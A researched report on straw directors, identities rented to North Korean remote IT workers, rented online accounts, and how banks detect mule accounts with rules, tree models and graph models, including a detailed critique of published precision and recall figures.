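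Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments. One person can hold many appointments, so the number of verified people is smaller. Some of the remaining gaps in verification are probably oversights, since ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* says that people who are both director and owner easily overlook the need to enter their code for each role.

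*Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions* (Young, 2026) reports that a court fined three directors in September 2026, in the first prosecutions the Insolvency Service brought under the new rules. The directors had failed to verify their identities, so these cases provide no evidence of how many verified directors are fronts.

Like a bank's identity check, verifying a director's or owner's identity doesn't show who makes the company's decisions. The recruits in the Elphysic case had genuine documents and could probably have passed verification. Someone who controls a company without owning shares can legally count as a person with significant control, but the registry generally depends on the company or that person to declare that control.

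Verification would still have caused the organisers some trouble. The husband whose wife signed him up would probably have had to take part, and a director who has verified their own identity will find it harder to claim, as the two Swedes did, that they never knew about the appointment. Linking each person's roles to one verified identity should also make it easier to count the companies they head. Companies House's *Equality impact assessment for identity verification* says that people who file documents on a company's behalf must verify only in a later phase. That requirement could matter more in a case like Elphysic's, where other people sent in the forms.

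### Signals of a straw director

The simplest sign of a paid director is one person heading many companies. The Czech law firm describes white horses who sit on dozens or hundreds of boards. Swedish investigators found in 2014 that a fairly small group of målvakter served very many companies, which made them easy to map. In Britain the same sign would have picked out the recruits with 24 or 58 companies, but they resigned within weeks or months. Compass Star asked its Filipino applicants to confirm that they had never been a director of a UK company, so counting appointments would have missed many of the people who replaced those recruits, but the shared addresses exposed them.

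Another signal is a director whose circumstances don't fit the business. Bisnode, a data company, counted Czech company heads whose official address was a town hall, which can mean they have no fixed home. According to European Interest, it found 324 at one Prague district's town hall and 164 at another, where the number had risen 131% since its previous study. Bisnode said only that some might be white horses, and some could be genuine business owners who have lost their homes. Qdos' *Court upholds HMRC's right to deregister mini umbrella companies* lists similar warning signs for mini umbrella companies, including foreign directors with no experience of the UK labour supply industry.

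Having no auditor is a weak warning sign on its own. Of the 47 Swedish companies, 46 had no registered auditor when they went bankrupt, but about 61% of all Swedish limited companies, and 90% of new ones, also had none in 2019. A rule based on this alone would flag a large number of honest firms. A change of directors followed quickly by the auditor's removal is a more specific sign, and 13 of the 47 companies dropped the requirement for an auditor after a takeover.

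Latvia keeps a public list of "risk persons", which includes people who were officials of a company when it developed the problems that led the State Revenue Service to suspend its business. The list can warn the next registrar or bank, but only after a first company has got into trouble. In a Latvian television investigation by Nekā personīga (2019), a man selling fictitious directors, who had an obvious reason to reassure customers, said that none of his clients had ended up on the list.

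Tax authorities can also try to predict which companies are fraudulent. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) uses Bulgarian tax records of who trades with whom, along with each company's age, size and labour costs. Information about trading partners was important for finding suspicious companies. The method is designed to find fraudulent companies, so investigators would still have to work out whether a director was a front.

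The clearest count comes from the Swedish authority, which identified 1,651 companies with obvious links to målvakter in a project from September 2016 to April 2017. It was looking for companies with tax debts, so it could easily have missed a straw director whose company filed its returns and paid most of its VAT, as Elphysic did.

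## Real identities rented for remote jobs and online accounts

A straw director can do the whole job from another country, as Compass Star's recruits in the Philippines did, but a remote job often requires somebody in the employer's country. An American employer may post a laptop to the new hire's home, send them for a drug test and ask them to hold up a passport on a video call. For a programmer in China to do the job under an American's name, somebody in the United States has to handle these steps.

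North Korea runs such schemes on a large scale. Sanctions bar North Koreans from working for American companies, so the government sends thousands of IT workers to China, Russia and other countries to get remote jobs under other people's names. *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* (Gerut, 2026) reports a UN estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year in salaries. The government receives an estimated 85–90% of what the workers bring in, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

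Some of the Americans whose names appear on these jobs are victims of identity theft and know nothing about the jobs. Others rent out their identities, and only these people are fronts. They may also sit for interviews or take in laptops. US prosecutors use "facilitator" for anyone who helps, including people who look after laptops for jobs held in strangers' names.

### What the local helpers do

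The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes how Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong let a man in Shenyang, China, work remotely under his name. In January 2023 the man in Shenyang sent a Virginia company a CV in Vong's name with an invented degree and 16 years of invented experience as a software developer. Two months later Vong attended an online interview with the chief executive and held up his own driving licence and US passport. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong installed remote-access software on the company's laptop, and the man in China used Vong's login to do the work until July.

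Vong interviewed as himself and was a US citizen, as the job required. He lied about his qualifications and about who would do the work. A call to the university might have stopped the application, because a controller who chooses a front for their citizenship may have to invent the rest of the front's CV.

The laptop host makes a foreign worker appear to be logging in from an American home, as Christina Chapman did in Arizona. She was living in a trailer without running water when someone contacted her online and eventually offered to make her the US face of a foreign company, according to AARP's *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*. When agents searched her house in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, each of which she had labelled with its employer and identity. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad. Chapman told the FBI she didn't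 know North Korea was involved, but she had written during the scheme that she could go to federal prison.

Some checks, such as drug tests, require a person to be physically present and can't be passed with software. The Justice Department says Alexander Paul Travis, a serving US soldier at the time, and Jason Salazar both appeared for drug tests on behalf of overseas workers. The FBI has also seen facilitators give fingerprints and appear on camera in meetings, and Gerut describes people who sat in an office pretending to work because the employer had ordered staff back. In a live interview, by contrast, software can turn a North Korean accent into an American one, one security researcher told a UN meeting.

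Facilitators sometimes even make threats on a controller's behalf. The FBI says some have gone in person to intimidate companies that removed accounts linked to the workers.

Whoever receives the wages acts much like a bank mule. Chapman received some workers' pay by direct deposit into her own accounts and sent money overseas. Two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, set up shell companies such as Hopana Tech. The companies had no employees or business, but their accounts received millions of dollars from American employers, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

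The FBI says that North Korean workers increasingly hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do their assignments for a fraction of the salary. An employer who discovers that a developer is really in Lahore could therefore still be two steps away from the controller.

### How a rented name differs from a stolen one

Using a stolen identity usually requires some forgery. The Wangs' network took Americans' details from background-check databases and put them on fake Social Security cards and California driving licences with the North Koreans' photographs. Good document checks might catch these. The FBI recommends requiring a passport, several forms of identification or live verification, and using E-Verify, the US government's system for confirming that a new hire may work there. It says these measures "can raise friction". They would not have stopped Vong, who had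 a real passport and could appear live.

The FBI says the workers are now turning to paid facilitators, partly to get around improved detection. It gives no figures, but the shift makes sense, because a real person with a real licence becomes more valuable as employers get better at spotting forged ones.

An undercover operation in 2024 shows that a passed identity check can be misleading. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX, worked with a partner who created a front company and advertised jobs. One applicant claimed to be from Austin, Texas, but knew little about life there. The investigators insisted that he verify his identity in person, expecting him to drop out. Instead, a young man whom Gerut calls David, who was not the man from the video interviews, came with a genuine government ID and passed. Barnhart said that until David appeared, the investigators had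 thought the identity was stolen.

The investigators spotted the substitution because they could compare the face at the interview with the face at the ID check. An ordinary employer might well have found nothing wrong, since a company that leaves interviews to a manager and identity checks to an outside firm may never compare the two faces.

David later told Gerut that he was a victim. He denied accepting a laptop for anyone and said that tax records showed ten jobs in his name dating back to 2021, when he was 19. Barnhart thinks David was a poor student earning extra cash. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone who rents out their identity can't easily get it back, and the rental can become theft. In early 2026 David's name was listed on the board of a staffing company that Barnhart's team considers a North Korean front. Barnhart says that people like David "might not even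 know" they are still part of the scheme.

People whose identities are stolen also have more reason to contact the authorities than willing renters, who, like paid mules, have reason to keep quiet. Victims in the Chapman case ended up with false tax liabilities, and one was refused unemployment benefit because a worker was using their Social Security number.

### What the prosecutions show

The figures below come mostly from the Justice Department. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) gives Chapman's fees, and CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* covers Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) describes how John Kurrle, a defence contractor, lent his identity and top secret clearance.

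| Facilitators | Period | Employers | Wages brought in | Facilitators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | About three years, to October 2023 | 309 in the US | $17.1 million | $176,850 (1%) |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six people (up to 14%) |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 2021 to May 2024 | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Not stated |
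| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | 64 | $943,069 | $89,000 (9%) |
| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | A few | More than $250,000 | $15,100 (6%) |
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis | September 2019 to November 2022 | Not stated | $1.28 million | $59,347 (5%) |
| Vong | 2021 to 2024 | At least 13 | More than $970,000 | Not stated |
| Kurrle | June to October 2025 | At least 2 | About $7,000 | Not stated |

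Audricus Phagnasay, Salazar, Travis, Vong and Kurrle lent their own identities. Prosecutors describe the identities in the Chapman, Wang and Didenko cases as stolen, and Prince supplied workers who used false and stolen identities. The cases in which Americans lent their own names account for less than a tenth of the wages in the table. Renting is probably more common than this suggests, because people who rent out their identities rarely complain, and one rented identity makes a smaller case than a house full of laptops. Some cases also don't fit neatly into either group. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) counts 68 stolen identities in Chapman's case but also refers to names that were "stolen or borrowed", and Kurrle admitted using a third person's identity without consent.

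Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website called Upworksell where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income*, which draws on court documents, says he managed "as many as 871 proxy identities". This often-cited figure is an upper limit on the identities he handled, and it doesn't mean that 871 people got jobs. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, but a forfeiture order doesn't reliably show what he earned.

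#### How investigators found them

Chapman's case began when a company reviewing its hiring noticed discrepancies in one employee's addresses, looked at LinkedIn and found two profiles, one of them superficial. It contacted the FBI. Agents obtained records showing that the company's laptop had gone to an address that didn't match the employee's, and that many other devices had gone to the same house. Chapman had also posted a TikTok video that showed the shelves of laptops. Each of her 309 employers could see one laptop going to one home, but only someone with records from many companies could see how many were going there. Shared addresses also exposed the mini umbrella companies.

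A California company hired a software engineer under Kurrle's name for a military AI project, then found the problem without outside help. On a video call to confirm the engineer's right to work, staff noticed that the person on screen didn't match the age or appearance of Kurrle, who is 62. The company ended the job before any work on the military contract began, after paying almost $2,200 for 32 hours of onboarding. Outside researchers had already linked Kurrle to the workers, but Barnhart was unsure until recently whether he was a helper or a victim.

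In its announcements on the Wangs, Didenko, Prince, Vong and the three men in Georgia, the Justice Department doesn't explain what first led investigators to them. That makes it hard to learn from these cases which checks work. Employers may have noticed something odd, or investigators may have found one facilitator through another.

Large laptop farms may also be a declining source of leads. The FBI says that the workers now use more farms with fewer laptops at each, so that one raid does less damage. The raids fit this description:

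- In October 2023 agents found more than 90 laptops in Chapman's house.
- In October 2024 searches at eight locations in the Wang case produced more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices.
- In September 2026 agents seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, or fewer than five per home, according to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*.

Agents chose these targets, so the numbers don't measure the typical laptop farm. But a home that receives four laptops looks much more like an ordinary shared house than one that receives ninety.

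Most employers will have to rely on several weak signals. The FBI lists remote-control software, attached hardware that lets someone operate a laptop from elsewhere, and frequent changes of bank account or address. It warns that no single indicator is reliable and that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate staff. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* notes that people who secretly hold several remote jobs may also have odd work patterns and deceive their employers, without any connection to North Korea. Okta, which sells login software, was tracking 130 identities that it linked to North Korea and thought these were only a small sample.

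#### How long the jobs lasted

Most of the schemes in the table ran for three years or more. Prosecutors allege that Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, who were charged in October 2026, hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026 for workers who earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies. But a scheme can run for years even while its workers keep losing jobs.

Dividing total wages by the number of employers gives a rough idea of how long each job lasted. Chapman's workers earned an average of about $55,000 per company. The jobs offered under Kurrle's name paid $120,000 to $190,000 a year, so $55,000 would be three and a half to five and a half months' pay. For Prince's group the average was about $15,000, or four to seven weeks' pay at the same salaries. The jobs lasted longer if real salaries were lower, and some workers reportedly stayed for years. The figures also don't show why the jobs ended.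 Some employers probably discovered the deception, while others may have fired a bad programmer or finished a project.

Co-conspirators using Kurrle's real identity sent out at least 88 job applications and received nine offers, but the longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800.

The cases that have reached court seem to be a small part of the whole. The wages in the table and the amounts alleged against Bostelle and Pena total a little under $30 million over about seven years, while the low end of the UN estimate is $250 million for one year. These figures don't give a reliable detection rate, because the UN estimate also covers other countries and may be far from the true figure, and the list of prosecutions is incomplete.

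#### What the facilitators earned

Most facilitators were paid poorly. Chapman kept about 1% of the money earned through her laptops and was sentenced to eight and a half years. Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis all lent their identities and hosted laptops, but Phagnasay earned at least $3,450, Salazar at least $4,500 and Travis at least $51,397. Knoot got 18 months in prison for a scheme that earned him $15,100.

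According to a news article reposted by CryptoRank, people who lend their identities for freelance work usually keep about 20% of the earnings. This is weak evidence, but someone who rents out a single identity could plausibly get a better rate than someone who hosts laptops in bulk. A 20% share would be similar to what the better-paid British mules kept, but a mule may handle only one payment, while someone whose name is on a job may have to answer to an employer for months.

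### Accounts that have already passed their checks

A controller can rent an account instead of an identity document. The account may come with a completed KYC check, good reviews or years of ordinary activity, which a new applicant cannot produce quickly. For this reason, the FBI says, North Korean workers pay to use other people's social media and professional networking accounts and apply for jobs with them. Didenko's customers used the identities he supplied on online freelance platforms. He also gave them access to money-transfer services, so nobody had to open an account at an American bank in person.

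The workers may do the recruiting themselves. The Security Alliance monitored several North Korean workers' profiles and found that some handled technical tasks while signing up new "collaborators". It could not tell whether dedicated recruiters also existed.

Platforms can make this harder. In October 2023 the Justice Department said information-sharing between government and companies had cut one group of workers off from its preferred freelance and payment services. The FBI's 2026 warning still describes workers who rotate through accounts as platforms ban them, so the bans evidently hinder the workers but have not ended the trade.

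People can rent out delivery, advertising and crypto-exchange accounts in much the same way. A courier without the right to work wants an account from someone who has it, and a banned advertiser wants one with a clean record. The North Korean prosecutions provide little evidence of the size of these markets, because most of them concern salaried jobs and freelance contracts.

A platform can respond with repeated face checks, asking for a new selfie at login or at the start of a shift and comparing it with the photograph on file. Unlike a check at onboarding, this tests who is using the account today. It should work well when the front has sold the account and disappeared, but less well when the front is still being paid and can take the selfie.

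In the job cases, Kurrle's employer caught a mismatch because the wrong man appeared on the call, while David came in person and passed. Neither case shows whether repeated checks reduce renting across a platform. A platform couldn't tell from its own count of failed selfies either, because failures could drop if fewer people rent out their accounts or if more of those who do stay available to be photographed. A delivery company could find out which by sending staff to meet a random sample of couriers and compare their faces with the account photographs.

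## Finding mule accounts that have passed the checks

A delivery company can send someone to look at a courier's face, but a bank with millions of customers mostly has to judge them from its records. The records show what each account receives and pays, where the holder lives and often which phone or computer they log in from. None of this proves that someone else is in control, so the bank has to look for patterns that are common among mules and rare among other customers.

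### Signals in the bank's records

Money that leaves soon after it arrives is a common sign of a mule account, because the controller wants to move it before the victim complains. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the British think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), measured how quickly this happens. It used records from Lloyds Bank of £7.2 million that left known mule accounts between 17 June and 11 August 2024. Nearly 28% of the money these accounts received was gone within 15 minutes, and a further 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day.

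These figures come from one bank, Lloyds, which also funded the study. They cover only mules the bank had already identified, and if it looks for fast-moving money, it will have caught more of the fast mules than the slow ones. A test based on speed alone would also flag many honest customers, since people often pay rent or move savings on the day their wages arrive. The average onward bank transfer in the data was £532, which could easily be rent. A bank would need the same timings for ordinary accounts to work out how many honest customers the test would flag.

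Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, carried 57% of the money out of the accounts, debit cards about 18% and cash withdrawals 10%. Many of the card payments were for food, drink and taxis, so some of this was probably the mules' own spending. But an international remittance firm received the most card money, and a cryptocurrency exchange received the third most. A bank that monitored only Faster Payments would miss more than two-fifths of the money.

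About 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. This fits the British survey of mules, in which about three-quarters of episodes involved an existing personal account. Westmore and Owen infer that controllers prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks. That may be right, but many people keep the same bank account for decades. If well over 20% of ordinary Lloyds accounts are more than five years old, mule accounts are younger than average. Either way, extra checks on new accounts would miss most of these mules.

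An older account gives the bank past activity to compare with new activity. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that calculates 280 measures for each customer. Some compare the past seven days with the past 180, which can reveal a sudden burst of payments. Others track how often money passes straight through the account, how many different people the customer pays, and whether those people have appeared in earlier reports of suspicious transactions.

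Shared details can link accounts that look harmless on their own. Mules working for one controller may send money to the same recipient or give the same address, much as hundreds of mini umbrella companies shared addresses. But families also share addresses, and thousands of unrelated customers pay the same electricity company, so these links help only alongside other signals.

A change of device should help reveal when a mule has sold her login, because the buyer will probably use a different phone or computer. George (2026), in a Malayalam-language report for the Indian newspaper *Mathrubhumi*, says that India's MuleHunter.AI system tracks devices and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. A device change would not have exposed the British mother who made the transfers herself while a man stayed on the phone, and honest customers also buy new phones. Published evidence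 on how much device data helps is limited. Only 16 of OCBC's 280 measures concern devices, sessions or channels, and the examples given count the channels a customer uses rather than detect a new phone. The 15 most influential measures all concerned the customer's profile or payments.

### Rules, decision trees and graphs

The simplest way to use these signals is a fixed rule, such as an alert for any account that pays more than a certain number of new recipients within a week. Staff can easily understand why the rule produced an alert. But a high threshold misses mules whose activity is modest, and a low one produces more alerts than staff can investigate. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2025) reviews 97 research papers and reports that rules remain widely used in practice, although individual laundering transactions often look normal.

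Suppose the man who bought the student's login receives £900 from three strangers and sends it all to one person within 40 minutes. A rule that flags accounts for paying many new recipients would not catch him, because he has paid only one.

A decision tree can score an account using a series of questions, such as whether most of the money leaves within a day, whether this week is unusually busy, and whether the customer has recently opened another account. Each answer determines the next question and, eventually, the score. Gradient boosting, the method behind the tree models in this section, builds hundreds of small trees in sequence and adds up their scores. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The software chooses the questions by learning from past cases.

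A graph model can also use information about connected accounts. If four other accounts had similar bursts of activity and sent money to the same recipient as the student's account, her score could rise even if her own payments were only slightly odd.

Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, tested how much this extra information helps. They used five years of Indian retail banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of India's central bank. The usable data contained 94,063 labelled accounts, of which 2,488 (2.6%) belonged to confirmed mules. They trained their models on 70% of the accounts, used 15% to choose settings and tested the models on the remaining 14,110, which included 373 mule accounts.

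For the tree models, they reduced each account to 58 measures, such as the number of payments, their average size and the number of different counterparties (the people and businesses on the other side of the payments). The graph model works in four steps:

1. Every row in the bank's tables becomes a point. There are points for accounts, customers, transactions, counterparties, addresses, postal codes and branches. Links connect related rows, such as a payment and the account that made it.
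2. For each account it scores, the software removes records dated after a cutoff. It then takes a sample of the points that lie within three links of the account.
3. Each point combines its own information with its neighbours' information, three times over. After one round, the account's summary includes its own payments. After two, it includes information about other accounts at the same address. After three, it includes payments that other accounts exchanged with the same counterparties.
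4. A final calculation turns the summary into a probability that the account belongs to a mule.

The model isn't told which neighbours are mules. It has to learn from their activity and other details.

Each model needs a threshold, the score above which an account counts as flagged. Ahmad and Deodhar chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on the accounts set aside for settings. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that are mules, with recall, the share of mules found:

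F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is high only when both numbers are high. These were the results on the held-out accounts, with the number of mules among each model's highest-scoring accounts in the last two columns:

| Model | Type | Mules found (of 373) | False alarms | Mules in first 100 alerts | Mules in first 500 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroGraphSAGE | Graph | 337 | 68 | 92 | 340 |
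| RelGNN | Graph | 295 | 76 | 96 | 338 |
| LightGBM | Trees | 222 | 58 | 98 | 282 |
| XGBoost | Trees | 236 | 88 | 99 | 281 |
| CatBoost | Trees | 229 | 98 | 96 | 281 |

HeteroGraphSAGE, the researchers' own graph model, reached 90% recall and 83% precision. It found 115 more mules than LightGBM, the best tree model by F1. Its lead over XGBoost was slightly smaller, at 101 mules, but XGBoost raised 30 more false alarms than LightGBM.

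#### Why the tree models lead for the first 100 alerts

A team that can investigate only 100 accounts would do slightly better with XGBoost, whose first 100 alerts included 99 mules, compared with 92 for the graph model. After 500 alerts, the graph model had found 340 mules and XGBoost had found 281. Between alerts 101 and 500, 62% of the graph model's alerts were correct, compared with about 46% of XGBoost's.

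The likely reason is that some mules' own totals and averages are so unusual that a tree model can pick them out without information about other accounts. The mules that are harder to find have fairly ordinary figures, so information about shared addresses and counterparties becomes more useful. The graph model also receives individual payments with their dates, while the tree models receive mostly totals, averages and counts. Ahmad and Deodhar think these differences most likely explain the extra mules the graph model finds, although they did not test each difference separately.

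Another result supports this explanation. At first, the graph model sampled at most 32 neighbours per point at its second and third steps. The researchers then raised these limits to 512 and 128 and left the first step, which covers the account's own payments, unchanged. On a measure that averages precision across different levels of recall, the graph model's test score rose from 0.746 to 0.815, compared with 0.733 for the best tree model. So most of the graph model's advantage on this measure appeared only after it sampled more neighbours at the later steps.

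This doesn't show that a bank needs a graph model, because the tree models received no information about neighbouring accounts. A bank could easily supply some, such as the number of other customers at the same address. Ahmad and Deodhar cite an earlier comparison, GADBench, in which tree models with simple neighbourhood figures matched specialised graph models across ten datasets. OCBC's tree model already uses 47 network measures. A tree model with similar measures might have closed much of the gap on the Indian data.

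The lead in the first 100 alerts is also small, at seven accounts. The researchers trained each graph model only once, so a second training run might have changed the order. The gap of about 60 mules by alert 500 is less likely to be due to chance.

### How far to trust the 90% figure

Ahmad and Deodhar's labels come from past investigations and count an account as innocent unless investigators confirmed it was a mule. The model was therefore trained to treat undetected mules as normal customers. It found 90% of the *known* mules in the test, but its recall for all mules could be much lower.

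Uncaught mules could make the model's true detection rate much lower than reported. Suppose the held-out data contained another 373 mules whom nobody had caught, for a total of 746. The model flagged only 68 accounts without a mule label, so even if all of them were really mules, it would have found 405 of the 746, or 54%. Each hidden mule among those 68 would also make the model's precision better than reported. Deprez and colleagues describe the same problem across research on money laundering and recommend methods that treat unconfirmed accounts as unknown rather than innocent.

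#### One day before the investigation ends

The researchers scored each mule account using records up to one day before its flag date, which is when the investigation concluded. They also removed columns that recorded what happened afterwards, such as account freezes. Without these precautions, a model could "detect" a mule from the result of the investigation.

But by the day before an investigation ends, a mule may have been moving money for weeks. In the Lloyds data, more than half of the money left within an hour of arriving, so a model that needs most of a mule's history may identify the right account only after the money has gone, though it could still prevent later thefts. The investigation may also have affected the account's activity before it ended. For instance, the bank may have started blocking payments, or the mule may have noticed questions and stopped using the account.

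A more demanding test would score the same accounts an hour, a day and a week after the first stolen payment arrived. Recall would probably be lowest after an hour, but that figure would be more useful than the later ones to a bank that wants to stop the money.

#### When to score an innocent account

Innocent accounts have no flag date, so Ahmad and Deodhar scored each one using records up to the day before its last transaction. This cutoff makes the two groups differ in ways unrelated to crime. Every innocent account has a transaction one day after its cutoff, while a mule account may have been quiet for weeks before its flag date. Innocent accounts still active when the data ended in July 2025 also have cutoffs close to that month, but the mules' cutoffs depend on when investigators finished with them.

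A model might learn to recognise these differences instead of mule behaviour. The graph model receives the age of each record relative to the account's cutoff, and the researchers acknowledge that this could expose it to any regularity in the cutoffs. The tree models also receive ages measured against the cutoff, so the effect could inflate every result in the table. Nobody has measured its size. Ahmad and Deodhar say it would be better to tie the cutoff to an event unrelated to the account's own activity. One way would be to give each innocent account the scoring date of a randomly chosen mule.

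They also split the accounts at random rather than by date, so some mules in the training data may be more recent than those in the test data, and members of one network could appear in both. This makes the test easier than a bank's job of finding next month's mules using last month's cases. Zhang and colleagues came closer to real use by training on earlier cases and testing on later ones.

### When mules are rare

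Mules made up 2.6% of the accounts in the Indian data because the Innovation Hub released a selected set of labelled accounts. The share is probably far lower at most banks. Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection*, which describes a project with one of India's largest private lenders, puts true positives at less than 0.0035%.

Suppose a bank with one million accounts uses the graph model, and 1 account in every 1,000 belongs to a mule. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same as in the test:

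- There are 1,000 mules, and the model finds 337 ÷ 373 of them, or about 903.
- There are 999,000 innocent accounts, and the model wrongly flags 68 ÷ 13,737 of them, or about 4,945.
- Precision is 903 ÷ (903 + 4,945), or about 15%.

The same model that was right about five alerts in six in the test would now be wrong about more than five in six. Precision falls further as mules become rarer:

| Mules per million accounts | Mules found | False alarms | Precision |
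|---|---|---|---|
| 26,435 (as in the test) | 23,884 | 4,819 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 903 | 4,945 | 15% |
| 35 (0.0035%) | 32 | 4,950 | 0.6% |

The last row assumes that Ashoka's figure refers to accounts, which its description doesn't make clear.

A bank could get precision above 15% by raising the threshold and flagging only the highest-scoring accounts, but it would miss more mules. XGBoost's first 100 alerts contained 99 mules and one innocent account. At the same rates, a bank with a million accounts and 1,000 mules would find about 265 mules and raise about 73 false alarms, for a precision of 78%. The graph model's first 100 alerts included eight innocent accounts. At those rates, the same bank would find about 247 mules and raise about 582 false alarms, for a precision of 30%.

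This would make the tree model much more attractive to a bank with few investigators, even though it found fewer mules in the full test. But the calculation depends on whether a model made one mistake or eight, and such small numbers can easily change between samples. LightGBM made two mistakes in its first 100 alerts, which would lower precision to about 64%. To choose between the models, a bank would need to test them on many more innocent accounts.

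A threshold chosen on one set of accounts can also work badly on another. RelGNN ranked accounts better overall than HeteroGraphSAGE but found 42 fewer mules. Its chosen threshold was 0.98, near the top of its range, where a small shift in scores made it miss many mules. As customers' behaviour changes, a bank that never updates its threshold could lose recall in the same way.

### What happened at banks that use these systems

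OCBC replaced a set of rules with a LightGBM tree model. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the bank, report that analysts confirmed 61% of the rules' alerts as mules and 89% of the model's. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, which implies that confirmed mules rose from about 129 a month to about 269. The researchers report a smaller gain of 60% more cases than existing reviews found, perhaps because other reviews would have caught some of the same people.

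The bank can get such high precision partly because its analysts investigate only the highest-scoring cases. Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and three full-time analysts investigate about 100 of them, or at most one in 200. Nearly all of the cases they investigate can be mules while many other mules score too low to be investigated.

Zhang and colleagues also report 82% recall, but they measured it only on cases that the police or an analyst had examined, so any other mule could not count as a miss. Like the Indian result, this figure is little evidence of how well the method finds mules who have never attracted attention. The researchers acknowledge that some of the customers they labelled innocent may be undetected mules.

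The 89% figure has a different weakness, because a persuasive explanation from a language model might lead an analyst to confirm a doubtful case. OCBC uses a language model to write a short explanation of why each account looks suspicious, and analysts read it before deciding. Analysts said the explanations made their work easier, but the language models the bank tested sometimes exaggerated how much a measure had affected the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues warn that the explanations could influence analysts' judgement. OCBC could check this by asking some analysts to judge the same cases without seeing the score or the explanation.

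The comparison with the old rules also covers only one month of live use at one bank. It is still good evidence that a tree model can give investigators a better list than rules can, because precision and the number of alerts both rose, which is hard to achieve just by moving a threshold.

The system can also be used to watch accounts before much money has moved. Analysts said that some high-scoring accounts had low transaction values and no clear wrongdoing yet. They could monitor these accounts for a few weeks, and many showed suspicious activity in that time. The researchers give no figures for how often this happened.

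The customer's age influenced the model's scores more than any other factor, and older customers tended to score higher. Older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but past investigators may also have examined them more often. A bank that uses age in this way risks repeatedly questioning older customers who have done nothing wrong.

#### MuleHunter.AI

India has the largest publicly described system of this kind. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub built MuleHunter.AI for banks to run on their own customers' accounts. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report*, it estimates the probability that each account is a mule, and each bank decides what to do. Twenty-six banks were using it on 31 March 2026. By late July, 29 banks were using it, according to a finance ministry answer to parliament reproduced in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat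 Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

Officials have given several encouraging figures, but none of them measures recall:

- MuleHunter was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month when nearly 20 banks had adopted it, according to Rediff's *RBI Governor*. This shows that it operates on a large scale, but not how many mules it missed.
- When six banks were using it, a Reserve Bank official said that 90% of its alerts were right, while 80% of alerts from other platforms were false, as Asia Insurance Post reported. This is a claim about precision, and the official described the results as early.
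- The same official said that Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy in detecting mule accounts, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI's fraud detection tool MuleHunter AI expands reach* (2025).

If "accuracy" has its usual technical meaning, the share of all accounts classified correctly, 95% is not impressive. A program that never flagged anyone would be 97.4% accurate on Ahmad and Deodhar's data. The official may have meant that 95% of alerts were right, which would be a much better result. Deprez and colleagues found that some research papers on money laundering also report only accuracy, although it is almost meaningless when criminals are rare.

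The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub's *MuleHunter.ai* page says the system finds more mules than fixed rules do, but it gives no numbers. OCBC's experience makes the claim plausible, but Ahmad and Deodhar's results can't confirm it because they tested their own models, not MuleHunter, on data from the Innovation Hub.

MuleHunter also feeds a shared register of suspects. Once one bank identifies a mule, other banks can check new applicants against the register and make further enquiries if a name appears. *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) reported in June that six banks had joined. Banks cannot get this information from a passport check. The student from the earlier example would not have been on the register when she first sold her login, but she might find it harder to open a second account.

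## Tracing who is in control and choosing a response

Suppose the student's bank flags her account after £900 from three strangers goes to one person within 40 minutes. The bank has her name, address and passport details, but it knows the man who bought her login only by what he did with the account. Only the payments, the logins and the student's memory connect him to her, and any of these leads can end before it reaches him.

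### From a flagged account to the controller

The bank has to choose between blocking the account and watching it. Watching may reveal more payments, recipients and logins that point towards the controller. But in the Lloyds data more than half of the money left within an hour, so victims lose money while the bank watches. Blocking the account saves what is left, but the controller soon finds out. Watching makes more sense before stolen money arrives, as with the suspicious but quiet accounts that OCBC's analysts monitored.

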